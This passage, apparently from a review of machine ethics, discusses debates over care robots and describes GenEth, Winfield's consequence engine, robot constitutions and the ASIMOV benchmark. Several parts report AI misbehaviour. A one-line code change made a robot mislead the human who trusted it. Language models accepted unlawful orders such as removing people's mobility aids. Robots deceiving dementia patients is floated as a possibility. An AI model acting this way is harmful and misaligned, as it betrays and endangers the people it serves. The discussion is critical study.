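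Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that these robots need better rules. A robot might stop whenever its patient says no, or remind her twice and then call a nurse. Either rule would often work, but the first would abandon a delirious patient, and the second would report a competent woman for skipping a vitamin. Designers could refine the rules further, and Alejandro Rosas, another of Poulsen's co-authors, thinks that this is enough for the care robots of his day. He argues that a patient's condition and requests are facts, so programmers can apply the ethical principles themselves and give the robot a rule for each set of facts.

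So a safety feature cannot settle the conflict, because safety is only one side of it. A fixed rule can, but the designers must first make an ethical decision about how much a patient's choice counts. Adam Poulsen, the lead author, proposes building safety in first and letting a robot make ethical choices only within those limits. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering but locks her out if she is about to hit something. This works well for wheelchairs. For the pill, it would always favour health if a missed dose counts as a safety matter, and the conflict is over whether it should count as one.

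It is harder to show that the robot itself needs to reason. In the interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson explains that the Andersons' software derived a principle for a similar dilemma from cases with clear answers. A health worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either harm her at all or deprive her of a great deal of benefit. "Fully autonomous" means roughly that she understands the consequences and is not swayed by pressure, irrational fear or the like. By this principle, the robot should accept a refusal from a woman who knows what she is doing, even if the pill is important, and should try again with a confused man who refuses his heart medicine.

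These answers are sensible, but the principle is so short that a programmer could write it as a fixed rule. As with the car that counts pedestrians and the one that counts obstacles, the difference between the two approaches would show only when the patient or her daughter asked for a reason, or in a case nobody had listed. Neither solves the hardest practical problem, telling whether a refusal is really autonomous, because confused people can sound very sure of themselves.

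This may be a reason to leave the judgement to a person when one is available. Formosa and Ryan would let a machine make it only where handing it to a human is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. A nurse can come to a patient on a staffed ward, but perhaps nobody can come to someone at home in the middle of the night. However, "too inefficient" is worryingly loose, since a hospital could use it to justify employing fewer nurses at night.

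### Limiting the context instead of adding ethics

Machine ethicists also argue that robots are becoming too complex for designers to predict, so robots need ethics to guide them when something unexpected happens. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead limit where such machines work. AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, makes moves that its designers cannot predict, but this harms nobody because it only plays Go.

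Formosa and Ryan report that Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher encloses the dishes in a box, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink might hit someone while washing a plate. For self-driving cars, the box would be a zone with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people could die as a result, because everyone outside the zone would still depend on human drivers, whom they consider more dangerous than self-driving cars. Even inside the zone, one car might break down in front of another.

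The Andersons also limit the context, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Andersons look for areas where the right principles are known, while van Wynsberghe and Robbins look for areas where a machine does not need principles. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's approach is fine for washing dishes, but it does not help much with care, because nobody can arrange a patient's home so that she never refuses anything.

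People are unpredictable too, and society lets them make moral decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond that society locks up people who do serious wrong, and that most of us assume a random stranger will not hurt us on purpose. Erica Neely, a co-author of the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, calls this a double standard, because society restricts only those who have already done wrong and presumes that the rest are harmless. She sees no reason to presume worse of machines that reason morally. One possible reason is that people have very long experience with one another and almost none with such machines.

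### Trust, misuse and better judgement

One argument for giving robots ethics is that people would trust them more. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what the public is supposed to trust. If it is the algorithm, someone has to open it to inspection. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct. If it is the development process, there should be standards and certificates like those for fair-trade goods. None of these measures requires a robot to reason morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think it is inconsistent to call robots unpredictable and then ask people to trust them.

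The Andersons hope to earn trust by making the robot's principle consistent and open to inspection. Formosa and Ryan think that ethics could raise or lower trust. People may trust a machine because they can predict what it will do or because they understand why it does it, and ethics can make a machine easier to understand but harder to predict. For example, a weapon that holds its fire when it detects a child is less predictable than an ordinary bomb. An ethical robot might even deceive a patient with dementia so that she takes her medicine. Winfield doubts that trust would have much to do with a robot's ethics, and notes that nobody will know without field trials. He would rather have a care robot answer questions such as "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?" so that its owner learns what to expect, which seems more useful than an assurance that the robot is ethical.

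Another proposed benefit is that an ethical robot could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that misuse is hard to identify and that such refusals limit people's freedom. In one of their examples, a woman who has been drinking with her partner tries to escape when he becomes violent, but her car will not start because it detects alcohol on her breath. They also ask whether a robot should fetch an old person a fourth glass of wine.

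The replies about the wine differ widely. Formosa and Ryan would usually fetch it, as a relative would. The Andersons treat the request as a conflict of duties, and would have the robot call the patient's doctor if the doctor has left instructions about heavy drinking. Poulsen ranks well-being above pleasure, which suggests the robot should refuse. Neely thinks the answer depends on the robot's purpose. A robot that only extends what its owner can do should bring the wine, while one that the owner has accepted as a guardian of his health should probably refuse, unless he is dying and the wine would comfort him. Not all of these people are ethicists, and more detail about the patient might bring their answers closer together. Still, the Andersons' conditions require agreement, and there is little here about an ordinary request at home.

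Neely considers preventing misuse a bad reason to build ethical robots, since almost any object can be misused. Winfield's experience suggests that building ethics into a robot can even create a new danger. He and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of its code, and a hacker could presumably do the same.

Some people hope that robots could be morally better than humans. James Gips, a computer scientist, wrote in 1994 that few people live as moral saints but that a robot could. It would be impartial and would never get tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that calling a robot morally better requires a standard of moral truth, which philosophers dispute, and that if a machine discovered moral truths unknown to people, they would have to take its superiority on faith. Consistency helps only if the machine is right; otherwise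 it repeats the same mistake. Emotions may also be necessary for moral judgement. People who leave their moral decisions to machines may get worse at making them, and Aristotle considered practice in such decisions part of a good life.

Formosa and Ryan answer with the example of a car that must either kill a child or swerve into a tree and kill its passenger. A human driver would act on instinct, while a computer might have time to consider what is at stake. They say that this makes the machine morally better, and that their claim does not assume any objective moral truth. But considering the stakes is an improvement only if the machine weighs them sensibly, which still requires some standard, even if it is just what most people would accept on reflection. Susan Anderson expects machines to behave better than most people because nobody will build in our evolved habit of favouring ourselves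 and our own group. That is plausible for a robot with explicit principles, but less so for one that learned from human writing.

Poulsen responds to the worry that people will lose moral skill by recalling that Socrates expected writing to make people forgetful, and says that nobody has ever shown that it did. The comparison does not prove much, since people can lose one skill to a machine and keep another. Formosa and Ryan take the risk more seriously, but think it depends on how many decisions people hand over and which ones.

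Finally, building ethical machines might teach people about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt it. Psychologists find that emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of a situation all shape human moral judgement, so a machine that runs on ethical theory reveals little about how humans think. This is a fair point about psychology, but it doesn't show that such machines can't teach people about ethics itself. The Andersons say that no one had explicitly stated their software's principle about refused treatment before. Still, the chance to learn about ethics is a reason to do research in laboratories, not to sell robots, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not propose to stop the research.

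### A halt to sales

They propose a moratorium on the commercialisation of robots that claim to have ethical reasoning skills. Academics could then study the issues without exposing the public to the technology, and machine ethicists would have time to come up with better reasons.

Winfield, writing with Poulsen and colleagues in 2019, calls this premature, since commercial development had not begun and the only explicit ethical agents were a few simple laboratory prototypes. His view is otherwise close to the critics'. He doubts that using such robots in the real world is wise, and if they ever became practical, he would want a public consultation first, then stricter oversight than ordinary robots get.

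Formosa and Ryan would judge each ethical robot by the type of machine, where it works and what it is for, rather than approve or reject them all. They see no need for a toaster to make ethical decisions, but think robots that care for patients should eventually be able to, although they would be careful about how much care people hand over to these robots. They think a ban may be right for weapons that can kill on their own. This approach is more sensible than a single verdict on every ethical robot, but whoever has to judge a particular machine must still do most of the reasoning.

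Oddly, the moratorium would also keep a robot with ethical principles off the market but not one without them. The maker of the robot that lectured its patient about her pillbox claims no ethical skills for it, so the maker could go on selling it. The Andersons, by contrast, would not let that robot act alone until it had principles to act on. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could fairly say that it only needs a better design, but someone would still have to decide what it does when the patient refuses her pill. If no nurse is there to decide, the designers have to decide in advance or give the robot some way of deciding.

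## How robots have been given ethical principles, and how well it worked

Several research groups have built robots that take a person's wishes or safety into account before acting, but almost all of this work has stayed in the laboratory. *Machine Ethics: the design and governance of ethical AI and autonomous systems* (Winfield, Michael and colleagues, 2019) lists only five known experimental demonstrations, all very limited in their ethics and far from practical use. The Andersons' robot follows a principle that software learned from cases, while Winfield's robots predict what will happen to others and act to keep them from harm. More recently, developers have begun to use language models to control robots and to give the models written rules.

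### Describing a dilemma in numbers

The Andersons start from the *prima facie duties* of the philosopher W. D. Ross. A person should follow such a duty unless a weightier duty overrides it. For example, people should keep their promises, but they should break a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. Philosophers who hold this view have not given a general rule for deciding which duty takes priority, and say only that the answer is obvious in particular cases. The Andersons propose collecting cases whose answers ethicists agree on and having a computer find a rule that fits them all.

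Their 2006 prototype, MedEthEx, did this for patients who refuse treatment, and produced the principle about when a health worker should challenge a refusal. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extend the method to any dilemma between two actions. Their new program, GenEth, uses these building blocks:

- A **feature** is anything ethically relevant about an action, such as harm, benefit or respect for a patient's autonomy. A whole number gives the degree to which the action has it.
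- Each feature comes with a **duty** to minimise it (harm) or maximise it (benefit). A positive number means that an action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means that it violates the duty.
- An **action** is a list of these numbers, one for each duty.
- A **case** compares two actions by subtracting the worse action's numbers from the better one's.
- A **principle** is a set of alternatives, each of which sets a minimum difference for every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them reach all the minimums in at least one alternative.

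Suppose a patient refuses an important medicine, and a robot can either tell the nurse or keep quiet. The robot has two duties, to minimise harm and to respect autonomy. Scored on those duties in that order, keeping quiet is (-1, 1) and telling the nurse is (1, -1). If ethicists agree that the robot should tell the nurse, the case is represented as (1, -1) minus (-1, 1), or (2, -2). This means that telling the nurse is two degrees better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy.

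GenEth starts with no ethical knowledge, so an ethicist supplies the features, the numbers and the right answers. GenEth then checks them for consistency. If two cases have the same numbers but opposite answers, the ethicist has to correct an answer, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale. This check is useful even if nobody builds the robot, because it makes people state how they think the cases differ.

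### How GenEth learns a principle

For every case, the program also creates a mirror image in which the two actions swap places, so every plus becomes a minus. A correct principle accepts all the cases and rejects all their mirror images.

GenEth starts with every minimum at its lowest possible value, so the principle accepts every case. It then raises the minimums until the principle rejects every mirror image. If the principle now also rejects a genuine case, the program adds another alternative that accepts that case.

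The Andersons demonstrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. In their first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave her alone. Leaving her alone differs from taking control by (0, 0, 2). The numbers stand for preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Taking control differs from leaving her alone by (0, 0, -2). All the minimums start at -2, and raising the last one to -1 is enough to exclude taking control. From this single case, the program learns that an action is acceptable unless it respects the driver's autonomy two degrees less than the alternative.

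In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of her lane for no apparent reason, and the car should take over. Compared with leaving her alone, taking over is two degrees better on lane-keeping and two degrees worse on autonomy, a difference of (0, 2, -2). The first principle wrongly ranks leaving her alone higher, so GenEth starts again and finds a principle with two alternative conditions. An action is now preferable if it is at least one degree better on lane-keeping, or if it is no more than one degree worse on either lane-keeping or autonomy.

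Four more cases add speeding and danger to people. The car should not interfere with a driver who is speeding to a hospital, but it should take over from one who is driving far too fast for no reason, or who is about to hit a pedestrian and has not braked. In the last case, a bale of hay is ahead and a vehicle is close behind. The driver starts to brake, which would cause the vehicle behind to hit her, so the car should take control even though it may hit the hay.

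This technique is a form of *inductive logic programming*, in which a computer works out logical rules from examples. The Andersons chose it partly because it needs few examples, and ethical cases with agreed answers are scarce. It also produces rules that people can read. The Andersons report having proved that a simpler program, which gives each duty a fixed weight and adds up the scores, cannot capture how the duties interact.

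### When the robot should tell the nurse

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the principle that GenEth produced for medication reminders. It has three duties: to minimise harm, to maximise benefit and to respect the patient's autonomy. Actions score from -1 to 1 on harm and autonomy, and from -2 to 2 on benefit. Notifying the nurse is preferable to not notifying her if at least one of these is true:

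1. The harm difference is at least 1.
2. The benefit difference is at least 3.
3. The harm difference is at least -1, the benefit difference at least -3 and the autonomy difference at least -1.

A positive harm difference means that notifying the nurse does better at preventing harm.

Suppose a man refuses a medicine that would make him only a little more comfortable. Notifying the nurse brings slightly more benefit but shows him much less respect, so the differences are (0, 1, -2). The first two conditions fail because 0 is less than 1 and 1 is less than 3. The third fails because -2 is less than -1. For not notifying the nurse, the differences are (0, -1, 2), which meet the third condition, so the robot does not notify the nurse.

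If missing the medicine would seriously harm him, the differences might be (2, 0, -2). These meet the first condition, and the reversed numbers, (-2, 0, 2), meet none of the three, so the robot notifies the nurse.

Both answers are plausible, but the second does not fit easily with the Andersons' earlier principle from MedEthEx. By that principle, a health worker should accept even a harmful refusal if the patient's decision is fully autonomous. The patient is assumed to be a competent adult, yet the medication robot still reports him. Perhaps telling a nurse is a smaller intrusion than challenging him directly, and the nurse can still respect his choice. But he may disagree if he wanted to keep the matter private.

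### EthEl and the Nao robot

The Andersons' imagined care robot, EthEl (short for "ethical eldercare robot"), works in an assisted living facility and repeatedly ranks everything it could do, including charging its battery, visiting residents, fetching things and alerting nurses. A resident in the middle of a conversation says that he will take his medicine later, and EthEl accepts this because little is at stake. As he nears the point when, according to his doctor, he will soon be in a lot of pain, EthEl reminds him again. He ignores the reminder, so EthEl explains the problem. When he doesn't answer, it finds a nurse.

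The Andersons stress that EthEl uses its principle to find the best action, not only to veto bad ones. Bringsjord's proof checker can also identify an action as obligatory, but its minimum requirement is only that each action be permissible, which a care robot might meet by doing nothing all day.

The robot the Andersons actually programmed did much less than EthEl. It was a Nao, a small humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. According to their article in Scientific American, it could find a patient, bring them medicine, talk to them and email an overseer. Its ethical choices were whether and when to remind the patient again, when to accept a refusal and when to notify the overseer. The Andersons believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

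In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015), the robot's numbers came from an overseer, typically a doctor, who entered the time for the medicine, the greatest harm that could result from missing it (none, some or considerable) and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer entered the same information for the benefit. The robot then adjusted the scores of its possible actions as time passed. If missing a dose does no harm for an hour but considerable harm by the evening, respecting a patient's refusal can be right at first but wrong later.

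This division of work is sensible because a doctor knows far more than a small robot about what a missed dose will do. But it makes the robot depend heavily on what the doctor entered that morning. If the patient has become feverish since then, or has already taken the pill from another box, the robot will correctly apply its principle to the wrong numbers.

The Andersons later worked with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute on a Nao robot with a wider range of actions, including charging itself, looking for tasks and warning a patient who does not cooperate. It can re-rank its actions about ten times a second. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report using the approach in both a simulated and a real eldercare robot, but this does not show how patients would fare if they lived with such a robot for months.

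### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth's principles, the Andersons adapted Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. In their Ethical Turing Test, ethicists and the program answer the same questions about what to do. The program passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicists', though the Andersons do not say how many.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: medication reminders, whether to reconsider a patient's decision about treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, which gave 140 answers. They agreed with the program in 123 of these, or about 88 percent. The most sceptical ethicist disagreed on seven questions, but most of the ethicists agreed with the program on each question.

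This result is good but less impressive than it looks. About 60 percent of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, and the learning procedure guarantees the "right" answer in those. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 out of 112 answers, or about 85 percent. Since GenEth's dilemmas offer two actions, choosing at random would presumably match an ethicist's answer about half the time.

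A fairer figure would cover only new questions and only outside ethicists, which would leave about 11 questions and four people. The Andersons expect agreement to improve if they reword the questions to make the ethically relevant features clearer. Rewording might remove some misunderstandings, but it might also steer the ethicists towards the features the program already uses.

Most of the disagreement was about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. The Andersons find this reassuring, because they think a robot is less likely to work in such a sensitive area than in the other three. But a medication robot can easily face this question when a patient refuses her pill.

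The test also leaves out perception. The ethicists read descriptions of situations, whereas a robot has to work out what is going on from its sensors and records. A robot could answer every question correctly and still fail to notice that its patient has fallen asleep.

Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a different test, in which a judge sees pairs of actions, one by a person and one by a machine, and picks the less moral action in each pair. The machine passes if the judge picks the person's action more often. Winfield, Michael and colleagues note that Allen's group recognised that this standard may be too low, because people often behave badly and may tolerate less harm from machines than from each other.

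### Gaps between the training cases

GenEth's principles are certain to give the agreed answer in every training case. They may still give absurd answers elsewhere, as a little arithmetic with the finished driving principle shows. It prefers one action to another if at least one of these is true:

- The action does at least 1 better at staying in lane.
- It does at least 1 better at preventing collisions.
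- It does at least 1 better at preventing harm to people.
- It does at least 1 better at keeping to the speed limit, and no more than 1 worse at preventing harm.
- It does no more than 1 worse on each of lane-keeping, respect for the driver's autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a cyclist, and the car could pull her back. Pulling her back is preferable by the first condition because it is better for staying in lane, but letting her swerve is preferable by the third because it is better for preventing harm, so each action is preferable to the other.

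Hitting a cyclist is obviously worse than leaving a lane, but the natural reading here is that the two actions tie, and the Andersons let a robot choose freely among equally good actions. None of the eight driving questions in the Ethical Turing Test involved choosing between staying in a lane and keeping somebody safe, so the test could not reveal the problem.

Ties like this can also prevent the principle from ranking actions consistently. For example, suppose three actions differ only in lane-keeping and preventing harm, with scores of (0, -2) for A, (-1, 2) for B and (0, 1) for C. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but C beats A. The Andersons intend a principle to sort actions into groups from best to worst, but these three actions can't be sorted that way.

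The medication principle has gaps too. If notifying the nurse is one degree better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy, the first condition favours notifying her and the third favours keeping quiet. The scales allow 225 combinations of differences, and in 111 of them the principle ranks each action as preferable to the other. Many of these ties are harmless because the actions hardly differ. Others are strange, such as the tie that results when notifying the nurse brings two degrees more benefit and makes no difference to harm or autonomy.

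These gaps arise because GenEth raises the minimums only as far as the training cases require, leaving the principle as permissive as possible everywhere else. The Andersons acknowledge that their driving principle comes from relatively few cases and does not cover everything a car might have to do. They expect more cases to refine it, and they are probably right. If an ethicist entered the cyclist as a seventh case, GenEth would have to tighten the first condition so that it no longer allowed the car to pull the driver back.

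However, somebody has to think of the cyclist first, even though the principle was supposed to cover situations nobody had thought of. Because these principles are so short, engineers could at least have a computer search them for suspicious ties and ask ethicists about each one before the robot is used around patients or cyclists.

### Robots that predict who will get hurt

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) took a different approach, which needs no training cases. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, they gave a robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings. Before acting, the robot simulates its possible next moves and scores how dangerous each would be for itself and for anyone nearby. They call this part of the robot a "consequence engine".

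They illustrate it with a person walking towards a hole in the ground. The robot has four options, and danger ranges from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
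| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move least dangerous for the person. Here it moves forward and to the right, risking a minor collision to prevent a fatal fall. A robot that only avoided collisions would let the person fall.

The experiments used small wheeled robots called e-pucks and a hole that existed only in software. One robot, A, had the consequence engine. Another, H, stood in for the human and could not detect the hole. Every half second, A could simulate about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds ahead.

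When A was alone, it always avoided the hole on the way to its goal. When H headed for the hole, A left its path, got in H's way so that H turned aside, and then continued to its goal. This worked in every run, although Winfield and colleagues do not give the number of runs.

They then added a second "human", H2, so that two robots headed for the hole at once from the same distance. A saved at least one of them in 19 of 33 runs (about 58 percent), including 3 (9 percent) in which it saved both. In the other 14 it saved neither, sometimes because it could not settle on which robot to rescue. In one run that they describe in detail, A tried to rescue both and reached neither in time.

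The successes were partly luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so A sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other and dealt with that first. A crude rule such as "pick one at random and stick with it" would probably have saved more robots. This rule requires hardly any ethical reasoning, and it would also help a robot choose when GenEth produces a tie.

These conditions were very favourable for predicting consequences. A tracking system gave A everyone's position, a laptop ran the simulation, and the programmers had already included the hole in the simulation. A also could not respond to changes in its surroundings. In a real home, the robot would have to notice the hazard by itself. Winfield, Michael and colleagues point out that it would also have to judge the risk to a particular person, which is greater for someone frail and changes if a nurse is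 in the room.

People are also less predictable than e-pucks. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) describes a test in which a robot with a consequence engine had to get down a corridor past five simpler robots. It took a slightly longer path, and none of them came within its safety distance. But when two robots with consequence engines approached each other, they got in each other's way in one of five runs, because each had wrongly predicted that the other would keep going straight. They soon got past each other, as pedestrians do, but a robot trying to catch a falling patient might not have time to correct a wrong prediction.

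### Whether rescuing people is enough

Some critics say that a robot like A is merely very safe, not ethical. Winfield, Michael and colleagues reply with the example of a child who is looking at her phone and about to walk into a hole in the pavement. Stopping her keeps her safe, but it is also morally good. They say that a robot has no good intentions of its own, but that it puts its designers' good intentions into practice.

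This answer is reasonable, but A's rule is based only on physical danger. The rule would also make A block a repair worker who wanted to climb into the hole to fix a pipe, because it gives no weight to what he wants. GenEth's medication principle handles this conflict better because it represents autonomy separately from harm.

In a 2014 blog post, *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield denies that the robot is ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept, but argues that even minimally ethical robots could be useful. A moral philosopher whom Winfield, Michael and colleagues quote suggests describing such a robot in similarly modest terms, as able to attend to one kind of moral consideration, namely consequences.

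The remaining three demonstrations on their list were equally narrow. Bringsjord's group tested a robot that guards a prisoner of war and must decide whether to respond to an attack with violence. Like the group's proof checker, it uses deontic logic. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz built a robot that declines an instruction if it works out that it would be harmed by obeying. Jaeeun Shim, Ronald Arkin and Michael Pettinatti built one that watches a patient talk with a healthcare adviser. It can step in when the patient shouts or gets up to leave, or when the patient's records show a bad reaction to the medicine the adviser suggests. Arkin had earlier proposed a similar "ethical governor" for military robots.

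### Turning the same robot against people

A robot that can predict what will hurt people can also use its predictions to hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two Nao robots, one acting as a human and the other as her assistant. The human had to choose between two buttons on the floor. One brought a reward and the other a penalty, but only the assistant knew which was which.

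The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. It guessed where the human was going from the direction of her movement, and assumed that she would follow its advice if it pointed. It then scored the likely result of each option by how far she and the assistant would each end up from the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield made three versions:

- The **ethical** assistant maximised the human's score. If she headed for the wrong button, it waved its arms to point out the right one, and otherwise it left her alone.
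- The **competitive** assistant maximised its own score. It went straight to the right button and ignored her.
- The **aggressive** assistant minimised the human's score. If she headed for the right button, it pointed to the wrong one, and if she was already making a mistake, it did nothing.

The three versions of the robot differed in a single line of code. The aggressive version gained nothing for itself, and it could mislead the human only because she trusted it. Its predictions about her were exactly as good as the ethical version's.

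Any robot can be misused, but ethical design also gives it knowledge of people's goals and weaknesses, which a manufacturer could exploit to sell them things or a criminal to steal from them. GenEth presumably carries the same risk, because a robot that can rank its actions from best to worst for a patient can just as easily choose the worst.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered making the robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but doubted that it would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that ethical robots need regulation backed by law. Without such regulation, they thought, developing these robots would increase the risk of malpractice. Their conclusion seems right for robots that a company sells in large numbers, since one malicious update could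 reach all of them.

### Robots run by language models

Someone has to put every situation into numbers for GenEth, and Winfield's robots could recognise only the hazards in their simulation. A language model that also processes images can interpret a messy kitchen or an unusual request without having the situation put into numbers or its hazards built into a simulation. It can recognise that a child is reaching for a knife even if no programmer mentioned knives. This makes such models attractive for controlling robots, but also means that nobody has written down in advance how the robot will weigh competing considerations.

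Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to address this with "robot constitutions", written rules that guide the model's decisions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) proposes generating the rules from data instead of writing a few abstract laws by hand, as Asimov did in his stories. An AI model looks at undesirable situations, writes rules to counter them and summarises the rules into a constitution. Like GenEth, this method derives general rules from particular cases, but the rules are in ordinary language and no panel of ethicists has to agree on each case.

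The researchers also have the model amend its rules. In one method, it varies the details of a situation and checks whether the rule would still give a good answer. For example, a rule against giving people sharp objects might need an exception for a cook who asks for a knife. Amending tended to make the constitutions more general and could bring the answers from both generated and human-written constitutions closer to the desired ones.

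To measure this, the team created the ASIMOV benchmark, a large collection of test questions about *semantic safety*, which means safety that depends on understanding a situation rather than just avoiding collisions. Some questions come from hospital reports of injuries. The best generated constitution produced the desired answer 84.3 percent of the time, more often than human-written constitutions or no constitution at all. Google DeepMind released an expanded version of the benchmark in September 2025 that added video and new types of question.

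This figure is not comparable with GenEth's 88 percent, because the questions and the judges were different. Even with the best constitution, nearly one answer in six was wrong. Some questions are presumably debatable, and a robot in a quiet home would rarely meet situations as difficult as those in a test. But a care robot makes many decisions, and a small share of bad ones could do serious harm. AI models also helped to create both the rules and the test, so any type of danger the models tend to overlook could be missing from both.

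Other researchers have looked for the worst behaviour instead of the average. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt and colleagues (2025) asked several language models to make decisions for robots, such as what facial expression to show someone or whom to rescue. Some answers were openly discriminatory, such as labelling "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy but not European or able-bodied people. Models also accepted dangerous or unlawful instructions given in free-form language, including taking away people's mobility aids.

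These tests covered only what models answered, not what robots did, and newer models may do better. A robot could also have a separate check that blocks such actions. But the failures are worrying because they are so basic. Ethicists agree that a robot should not take away a disabled person's wheelchair because somebody told it to, so these models failed in the kind of case where the Andersons expect machines to be reliable.

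### Justification, coverage and testing

The designs differ in what they can tell a patient who asks for a reason, and in how anyone can check them:

| Design | Source of its rules | Reason it can give | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth | cases that ethicists agree on | the condition that decided the matter and the cases behind it | every combination of duty differences |
| Winfield's consequence engine | programmers | the outcomes it predicted | predictions and rescues in trials |
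| Bringsjord's proof checker | an ethical code that people choose | a proof from the code | whether each action follows from the code |
| Language model with a constitution | people or AI models | an explanation in ordinary language | answers to a sample of questions |

GenEth gives the most useful kind of justification. If the robot notifies the nurse because of the harm condition, it can cite that condition and the agreed cases that produced it. The patient can then argue that her case is different. A language model can give an explanation that is easier to understand and can respond to her objections, but its explanation may have little to do with what caused the action.

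Language models cover far more situations than the other designs. GenEth can't weigh a feature that no ethicist has entered, and the consequence engine considers only physical danger. Ethical judgments can also change a lot between situations that look similar. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 ordinary adults and 22 ethics experts about deceiving someone to keep their spirits up, either an older adult sorting pills or a child playing a board game. When the person was doing badly, the ordinary adults were significantly less willing to allow deception with the pills than in the game. Most of the ethical theories that the experts applied also gave less support to deception with the pills. A robot that learned about white lies only from children's games could therefore be dangerous around medicine.

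Designs that cover the fewest situations are the easiest to test. A computer can check all 225 combinations in the medication principle in an instant, which shows that it has many ties. Exhaustive testing is impossible for a language model because the number of possible scenes and instructions is practically unlimited. Developers can only test a sample and hope that it includes the cases that later go wrong.

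Even a perfect search needs a standard for what counts as wrong. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines. Some researchers tested their systems against human answers, some proved that their systems met a specification, and others only showed a few example scenarios or did no evaluation. A proof assumes that the specification is right. Tests can use public opinion, expert judgement or the law as the standard, but the public can be wrong, experts disagree, and the law allows most lies. Tolmeijer and colleagues think these problems matter less if machines stick to everyday situations, where people mostly agree on how to behave.

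A robot could combine two of the designs. A language model would assess the patient and estimate how much harm, benefit and loss of autonomy each action involves, and a short principle would then determine the choice. People could examine the whole principle and would only need to test a sample of the estimates. But if the model misclassified a confused refusal as a considered one, the robot would follow the principle and respect the refusal.

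## Whose agreement is needed

GenEth learns its principles from cases that ethicists agree on, and the Andersons would let a robot act alone only where ethicists agree. This condition rests on three separate claims:

- Ethicists agree about many cases, including those that robots will meet.
- When ethicists agree on an answer, their agreement is good evidence that the answer is right.
- Their agreement entitles somebody to build the answer into a machine and use it on people who may reject it.

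Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. Doctors agree that smoking is harmful, and they are right, but this does not entitle them to take away a patient's cigarettes.

### What ethicists agree on

Susan Anderson rejects ethical relativism, the view that right and wrong vary with a person's or a culture's opinions. According to Anderson and Anderson, she admits that experts still disagree about some dilemmas but maintains that they agree on many issues.

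Colin Allen, who proposed the test in which a judge compares a person's actions with a machine's, thinks philosophers seem more divided than they are. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he says that they gravitate towards hard cases because those test their theories. Utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that it is bad to stab the stranger in the next seat on a train, and that anyone we harm has a prima facie moral claim against us. Formosa and Ryan add that there is broad, though not universal, consensus on the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics.

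These examples don't help much, because it is already obvious that a robot should not stab passengers. Allen himself allows that people disagree about what counts as a harm and when it is acceptable to cause one, and the hard medicine cases depend on those questions. Consensus on the principles of medical ethics does not settle, for example, whether calling the nurse harms a man who wanted to keep his refusal private. The Andersons write that ethicists agree in many particular dilemmas, "hopefully in the areas where we would like autonomous machines to function", and a lot depends on whether they are right to hope so.

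*Philosophers on Philosophy*, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, reports the results of a large survey of philosophers in 2020. Support was split almost evenly among the three main families of ethical theory, with 31 to 37 percent for each. The philosophers agreed more about a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. About 63 percent would divert it, 13 percent would not, and the rest gave some other answer. This supports Anderson's point that people can agree on a case without agreeing on a theory. But 63 percent is a weak consensus for a machine to act on, and the Andersons do not say how large a majority they require.

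They also don't clearly define who counts as an ethicist. They describe ethics as a long-studied discipline within philosophy and want AI researchers to defer to its experts, which suggests they mean academic philosophers. Hospital ethics committees often also include nurses, chaplains and members of the public, who may know more about what it is like to refuse a pill. Whoever chooses the panel can also produce agreement by leaving out people who would object, for example by choosing only utilitarians.

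### Tonkens's objection

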